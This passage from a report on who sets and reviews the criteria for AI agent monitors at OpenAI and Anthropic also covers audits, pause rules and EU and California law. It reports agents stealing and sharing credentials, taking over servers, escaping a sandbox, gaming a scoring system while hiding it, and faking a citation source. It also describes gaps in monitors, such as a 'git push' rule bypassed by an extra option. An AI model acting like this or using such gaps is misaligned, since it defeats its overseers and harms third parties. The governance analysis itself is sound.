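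Anomaly detection misses misconduct that looks like normal use. For example, the agents could write to the July message board with the same permissions they had for installing packages. Anomaly detection also depends on when someone recorded the baseline for normal traffic. An agent is first known to have written its own file to Artifactory on 20 April, so a baseline recorded in June would have included the message board.

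OpenAI is now adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires". A tripwire is bait, such as a false password, that no legitimate task requires. Anyone who uses it is doing something they should not, so the monitor can flag any use without a further criterion and should raise very few false alarms. Tripwires are suited to catching agents that collect stray credentials, as the July agents did. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Tripwires would not catch an agent that does its damage with access it already has.

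### Alignment audits

Monitors are meant to catch misconduct when it happens, whereas alignment auditors search a model for bad tendencies. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can find a tendency they haven't been told about. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the problem was. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

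The experiment shows that auditors with enough access can discover an objective that nobody has described to them. But the teams knew there was something to find, whereas auditors of an ordinary model do not know that and cannot tell when they have looked hard enough. A model may also behave well because it recognises the audit. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists two related limitations: models may notice evaluations more often than it believes, and some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than it expects. The July agents fit the second, since OpenAI found that they were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had longer to work.

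People can audit a company's account of its monitoring as well as its models, and again the result depends on access. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the Risk Report's section on misalignment and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that Claude judged the section largely faithful but found one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed an incident that was among the most informative about its models. Claude could make these criticisms because it had seen the records, but it was a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) provides an outside view from METR. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could question its reasoning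 but had no independent way to discover what it left out.

### Reports from staff and outsiders

People noticed several of these problems before any monitor did. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May, and other staff noticed the long-running model working around its restrictions. People who work with agents every day can see that something is strange without a criterion for it. But they see only a small part of what the agents do, and they may not know which oddities matter. The team that saw the board could not have known that the model in training would learn from it.

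Observations are also of little use unless they reach someone who can connect them. By early July, one OpenAI team had seen the board, the responders on 27 June had traced an alert to it, and the people repairing Artifactory had found the agents' administrator accounts. Someone who knew all three facts would have found the folder names of 8 July much easier to recognise. A company can log such reports alongside the monitor's flags and name the affected system and the test in each, so that a search for "Artifactory" finds them all.

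Sometimes the first report comes from outside. In April 2026, someone told Anthropic that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which ran there for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological misuse. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

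## Who decides what is flagged, and who answers for a miss?

A monitor's verdict depends on decisions that different people make, often in different companies. Suppose an agent emails a company's customer table to its accountants. Who could have prevented the leak depends on what went wrong. The developer, which built the model and the monitor, may have left customer data out of the criteria. The deployer, the company that put the model to use, may have set the monitor to trust the accountants' email domain. Or the monitor may have paused the agent, and the employee who set the task may have let it continue without reading the explanation.

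### Writing the criteria

The developer writes the default criteria in Claude Code, Codex and OpenAI's misalignment monitor. It is harder to find out who at the developer writes them. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI conceded that its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams may need to work together on new kinds of misbehaviour, and promised clear ownership of such problems.

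By the autumn, OpenAI had divided part of its monitoring by purpose. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a layered monitoring system. In the later layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, two kinds of AI investigator examine suspicious cases. Security investigators look for incidents that may require someone to step in, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, while alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves research even if it poses no immediate threat.

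The agents' message board would have tested this division. Its first post was a research curiosity, but two months later agents were using a similar board to share stolen credentials. Alignment reviewers now compare reports across cases for recurring patterns, which should help, but someone still has to notice when a research topic has become an emergency.

A developer could make any of several teams responsible for the criteria. The researchers who run a training job know which shortcuts its tasks allow, but they lose time whenever a flag stops the job. Security staff know how intrusions work but may see nothing wrong with an agent that games its own score. Alignment staff study that kind of behavior but may prefer to keep watching an interesting case. A sensible arrangement would be for the researchers to state what each task permits and for a team with no deadline at stake to approve the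 criteria.

OpenAI has published a procedure for changing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a safety document that explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Five named officers, the executive leadership and the Safety Advisory Group (a committee of safety leaders from across the company) may propose changes. The legal department oversees the process, and material changes go to the oversight bodies of two boards. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The procedure covers only the framework itself, so an exception added to a monitor's instructions need not go through it, even though the exception could change what gets through the monitor that same day.

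### Making exceptions

Claude Code gives deployers far more control over exceptions. By default, its monitor treats only the folder the agent is working in and the online copies of that project as trusted. An organisation can use ordinary sentences to describe what else it trusts, and Anthropic advises writing them as if for a new engineer. For example, the organisation could write that its accountants may receive sales totals but not customer records, which is information the monitor would not otherwise have.

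Employees can add their own entries. They cannot remove the organisation's rules, but they can weaken some of them. Suppose the organisation adds a soft denial, "Do not change the billing database". If an employee adds the exception "Changes to the billing database are fine during migrations", the exception takes priority. The employee has then decided when the rule applies to their own agent. Anthropic therefore warns that soft denials are not a firm boundary. For actions that must never run, it tells organisations to use a separate list of fixed rules, which employees cannot override.

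Fixed rules are harder to argue with, but an action can more easily fall outside them. For example, a rule that requires human approval for any command beginning with "git push" does not cover the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push". An organisation may therefore want a fixed rule for the obvious form of an action and a hard denial, written in ordinary language, for its variants.

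A deployer can also discard Anthropic's criteria by accident. To add rules to a default list, the deployer has to include a placeholder that stands for the built-in rules. Without the placeholder, the deployer's own rules replace the entire list. Omitting it from the hard denials would remove the built-in rule against data exfiltration, and omitting it from the soft denials would remove the rules on force-pushing and production deployments. The deployer would also stop receiving Anthropic's later improvements to that list. An administrator can catch the mistake by running a command that prints the rules in force, but has to know to check.

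Claude can also draft the entries. A set-up command reads the project's files and the commands from recent sessions, then proposes a list of what to trust. The user accepts or rejects the whole draft and can edit individual entries afterwards. This saves time, but a user who accepts 30 entries at once may approve a destination that the agent used by mistake. Another command has a model criticise the user's custom rules and point out any that are ambiguous or likely to cause false positives.

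Anthropic restricts where exceptions can come from. The monitor ignores any of its own settings stored in a project's folder, because anyone who contributed to the project could otherwise add an exception unnoticed. But it does read the project's file of instructions to Claude, so an organisation should review changes to that file as it would changes to the monitoring policy.

OpenAI's guide to its misalignment monitor describes no comparable way to state exceptions in advance. If the monitor keeps pausing an agent that sends delivery lists to the same courier, the user can only review each case as it arises.

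### Setting thresholds

The developer also decides how much suspicion a case needs before anyone looks at it. In OpenAI's internal system, the first layer is a set of probes that OpenAI has tuned to miss as little as possible, even though this causes false alarms. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. OpenAI does this partly because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

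The people who own the threshold can use the sample to estimate how many problems they miss. If later layers find four real problems in the 5%, the cleared activity probably contains about 80 (4 ÷ 0.05), though an estimate from four cases is very rough. The estimate also leaves out any problem that the later layers fail to recognise. A single rare event, such as one agent posting a first note, has only a one-in-20 chance of getting a second look. For its largest training runs and its staff's use of Codex, OpenAI skips the probes and has a language model read the agent's recent work.

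OpenAI also promised a separate set of thresholds for training. Depending on how severe the misconduct was, staff would contain the model at once, correct the problem during training, or correct it before the next run. These thresholds determine whether a model continues to learn from behaviour that a monitor has already flagged, so they may matter more than the score that produces the flag.

Deployers have less influence over how sure the classifier must be before it flags something. Anthropic's guide explains how to change the classifier's rules and send it more commands, but describes no setting for this threshold. An organisation that wants fewer misses has to broaden its rules, even if its complaint is that the monitor requires too much certainty before applying the existing ones.

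### Reviewing flags

At OpenAI, people see a case only after several automated reviews have flagged it. A language model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the longer history and can run code to check evidence. For the most sensitive work, another stage compares the transcript with network logs and earlier incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring uses computing power equal to an estimated 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output.

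Models therefore make most of the decisions that a case does not need a human. The people who write the models' instructions and test what the models discard are responsible for those decisions. They can do this testing by inserting staged cases, as Anthropic did with five transcripts, and counting how many reach a reviewer.

In customer deployments, the user does most of the reviewing. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's external monitoring does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's reviewers. A user is the best judge of what they meant by "share the sales totals", but may be unable to tell whether a database command deleted ten records or ten thousand.

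Users also decide under time pressure, and the study of Claude Code's approval prompts found that people rarely stop a dangerous command when prompts are routine. Monitors pause an agent less often than such prompts appear, so users may take a pause more seriously. OpenAI's guidance gives no figures on how often users let an agent continue when they should not.

If a company builds its own product on OpenAI's models, its customers may see nothing unless the company shows it to them. OpenAI tells such companies to stop any further actions in the affected conversation, preserve the records, and put the available information in front of the person responsible for the task. Here is what happens when an alert arrives:

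1. OpenAI sends an identification number to the company's server.
2. The company's software uses that number to request the details.
3. The details include a request number and may include a short reason, but no transcript.
4. Staff look up the request in the company's own records and work out what the agent did.

The last step fails if the company kept no records. OpenAI warns that its alerts are not a complete history. The reason for an alert can be missing, including for customers who have arranged for OpenAI to keep no data. Those customers probably include some with the most confidential material, and they have the least help in finding out whether it leaked. An alert that marks a request as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, so staff have to check separately whether the agent stopped.

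Someone also has to turn the alerts on. In a ChatGPT workspace, only the owner can do this, and OpenAI says an administrator's role is not enough. If the owner is the person who bought the subscription, the company's security team may never receive an alert. Companies that use the API must set up alerts separately for each project, so a company with several products could easily leave one out.

Claude Code keeps a list of recently denied actions, where a user can tell the agent to retry one. An organisation can also record each denial automatically. But if the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action without adding it to the list. An organisation that counts denials to see how its policy is working will miss these cases, some of which may be the hardest to classify.

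So the people who review a flag rarely have all the information they need. The user knows what they asked for, the deployer knows who the accountants are, and the developer has the agent's reasoning. A good alert would combine these, for instance by showing the user's request beside the file the agent sent and the company's rule for that recipient. Privacy arrangements may prevent the developer from creating such an alert, but the deployer could create one from its own records.

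### Stopping activity

OpenAI's clearest change since July is a rule on when staff should stop a model's activity. On 27 June, its on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Now, when a severe alert pages the safety, security and research teams, they should pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The rule covers training and tests in which models use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI extended the rule to all tool use by its Astra models after finding on 7 August that they might have critical hacking abilities.

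Under the rule, responders have to justify letting the agent continue, whereas before they had to justify stopping it. This makes sense because pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the flag is real, multiplied by the harm of continuing, exceeds the cost of the pause. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and lost work, and an agent's escape would cost $5 million. The break-even chance is 20,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 0.4%. Responders would need to be more than 99.6% sure that the flag was false before letting the agent continue, and they can seldom be that sure after half an hour.

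On the same figures, fifty false alerts in a month would cost $1 million if responders could not clear any of them in time. That could put pressure on the rule. Staff might be tempted to grade alerts as less severe, since the 30-minute rule applies only to those that lead to a page. Whoever defines a "critical security boundary" therefore decides how often responders must either clear an alert in time or pause.

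An incident in September tested the arrangement. During training, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they are better evidence than a replay of July's events because staff had not staged the incident.

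OpenAI has since moved part of the decision from people to software. By late October, some critical alerts could pause a workload automatically. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that must give permission before a model in its research systems can produce output. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a monitor can signal Control Room to stop a training run, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. Every task that uses an agent must also have an approved safety justification. If Control Room itself fails, models in frontier research stop until it recovers, and OpenAI planned to extend this to the rest of its research.

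An automatic stop removes the risk that a tired responder dismisses an alert. It also means the people who write the criterion decide in advance what responders used to decide when an alert came in. They need to know how much disruption a needless stop causes, and someone else needs the authority to restart the work. OpenAI promised in August to settle these "decision rights", including who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. Restarting requires as much care as stopping. In July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal server, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

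In the same document, OpenAI promised a framework of severity-based triggers defining which behaviours staff must escalate and how to respond at each level. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published it. The company has described its paging and its stopping mechanism, but not what response a given behaviour requires. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, governs what the company discloses, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers incident response as one part of an overview from training to deployment. Until the triggers are public, outsiders can check whether OpenAI's staff responded quickly but not whether they followed the company's rules.

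### Reporting outside

OpenAI's reporting framework lets any employee submit a case of misalignment. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, investigators then determine what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify outsiders or conduct a broader safety review, have no deadline.

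Senior safety and alignment leaders at OpenAI decide whether a case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company therefore judges which of its own failures to make public. It released six reports with the framework. One describes an incident from October 2025, when a model could not find a source it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that. The public learned of this 11 months later. Under the new six-day target, other developers could have started looking for the same behavior almost a year earlier.

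The reports cannot show how common such behaviour is, as OpenAI says. To show this, the company would have to publish how many cases employees put forward and how many it decided to keep private. It says it wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

### What outside reviewers can check

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider with access can contribute. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the full text of the risk report, including five passages that it removed from the public version. METR asked more than two dozen questions over about three weeks. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it criticized some of the reasoning. After Anthropic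 revised the report, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones.

Anthropic had used a language model to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power. METR wanted Anthropic to ask the model more explicitly, in the scan's prompt, what behaviour the scoring rewarded. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and that Anthropic had then given those a basic check by hand. It recommended that Anthropic raise its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%, stage attacks on that monitoring, and use several different models for important scans so that the result would not depend on one model's blind spots.

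METR could recommend these changes but not require them. Because the two organisations were still piloting the process, Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, so readers have to trust that it would have let a harsher one appear. METR reports that it had to rephrase only one minor point, which did not affect its main conclusions, and that it wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

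In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These evaluators could examine raw flags and unflagged transcripts, whereas METR's reviewers mostly assessed a written argument. They might discover that a monitor had been switched off on some platform, which a report would omit if its writers did not know. But access alone would not let them change a criterion or publish a disagreement. The pledges' value depends on whether the evaluators can choose which records to read and say what they found without the company's approval.

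### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to developers, called providers, and to deployers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can watch for anomalies and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must give that task to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must suspend use if they have reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how a system performs after its release (Article 72) and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days (Article 73).

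None of these articles lists behaviours that a monitor must flag. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A company cannot give a monitor that definition as it stands, because the agent has finished acting by the time such a result appears. The Act leaves the company to work out which actions might lead to these results.

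These articles also apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so they usually would not cover an ordinary coding agent. An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models require their providers to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the company responsible under the EU's code of practice for those rules, and an American one under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

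California's law comes closer to naming a behaviour. The incidents that developers must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But this reporting duty doesn't require developers to look for such deception. A developer with a weak monitor would find less to report than one with a good monitor, and could appear safer.

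As OpenAI reads them, the two laws leave a lot uncovered. OpenAI defines a severe risk as anything that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. It defines loss of control to include a model escaping its developer's or user's controls, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. An agent that leaks one company's customer table would fall far below the severe-risk threshold, so the company and its customers would have to rely on contracts and other laws to settle who is responsible.

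### Who should set the criteria?

Developers can make the best case for writing the defaults. They see how their models misbehave across many customers, they have access to the chain of thought, and they can change a criterion within days. Few deployers could have written a rule about messages in folder names. But a developer loses time to its competitors if it pauses its own training. It also doesn't know what a given customer has authorised, so a single default would either block too much of a hospital's work or permit too much of a bank's.

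Deployers have that knowledge, and they answer to the people whose data the agents handle. A company's staff should therefore decide which destinations count as external and which transfers need a manager's approval. This argument is weaker when someone else is harmed. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's monitoring, and a company whose agent probes other people's servers may not notice or care that its monitor is too lenient. Many deployers will also lack the staff to review alerts, let alone maintain a policy.

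Public bodies can speak for those third parties and can set the same minimum for competing companies, so that a developer does not lose business by being careful. But they act slowly, and a regulation written in May 2026 that listed the channels agents may not use would have been out of date by July. Exact public rules could also encourage companies to comply with the wording instead of looking for new problems. Public bodies would do better to specify the outcomes every monitor must address, such as unauthorised access to other people's systems, and to require companies to report coverage, misses and response times.

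This would leave the detailed wording to developers and the permissions to deployers. It would not settle who may stop an agent. In that decision, conflict of interest matters more than knowledge. The person who loses time or money from a pause should be able to supply evidence that a flag is false, but should not decide whether the agent is paused.

Today the decisions are divided as follows.

| Decision | OpenAI's own research | OpenAI's monitor for customers | Auto mode in Claude Code |
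|---|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | OpenAI; which team approves the wording is not public | OpenAI | Anthropic writes the defaults; organisations and employees can add to them or replace them |
| Making exceptions | OpenAI; agent tasks need an approved safety justification | The user, who can let some paused tasks continue | Organisations and employees, except where an organisation has set a fixed denial |
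| Setting thresholds | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Reviewing flags | AI reviewers, then security and training staff for the most serious cases | The user, and the deployer's staff if they receive alerts | The user, and the organisation if it records denials |
| Stopping activity | Software in some critical cases; otherwise the paged teams, who should pause after 30 minutes of doubt | The monitor where the type of request allows it; otherwise the deployer or user | The classifier, before the action runs |
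| Reporting outside | OpenAI's safety and alignment leaders, within its legal duties | No procedure in the monitor's guide | No procedure in the configuration guide |
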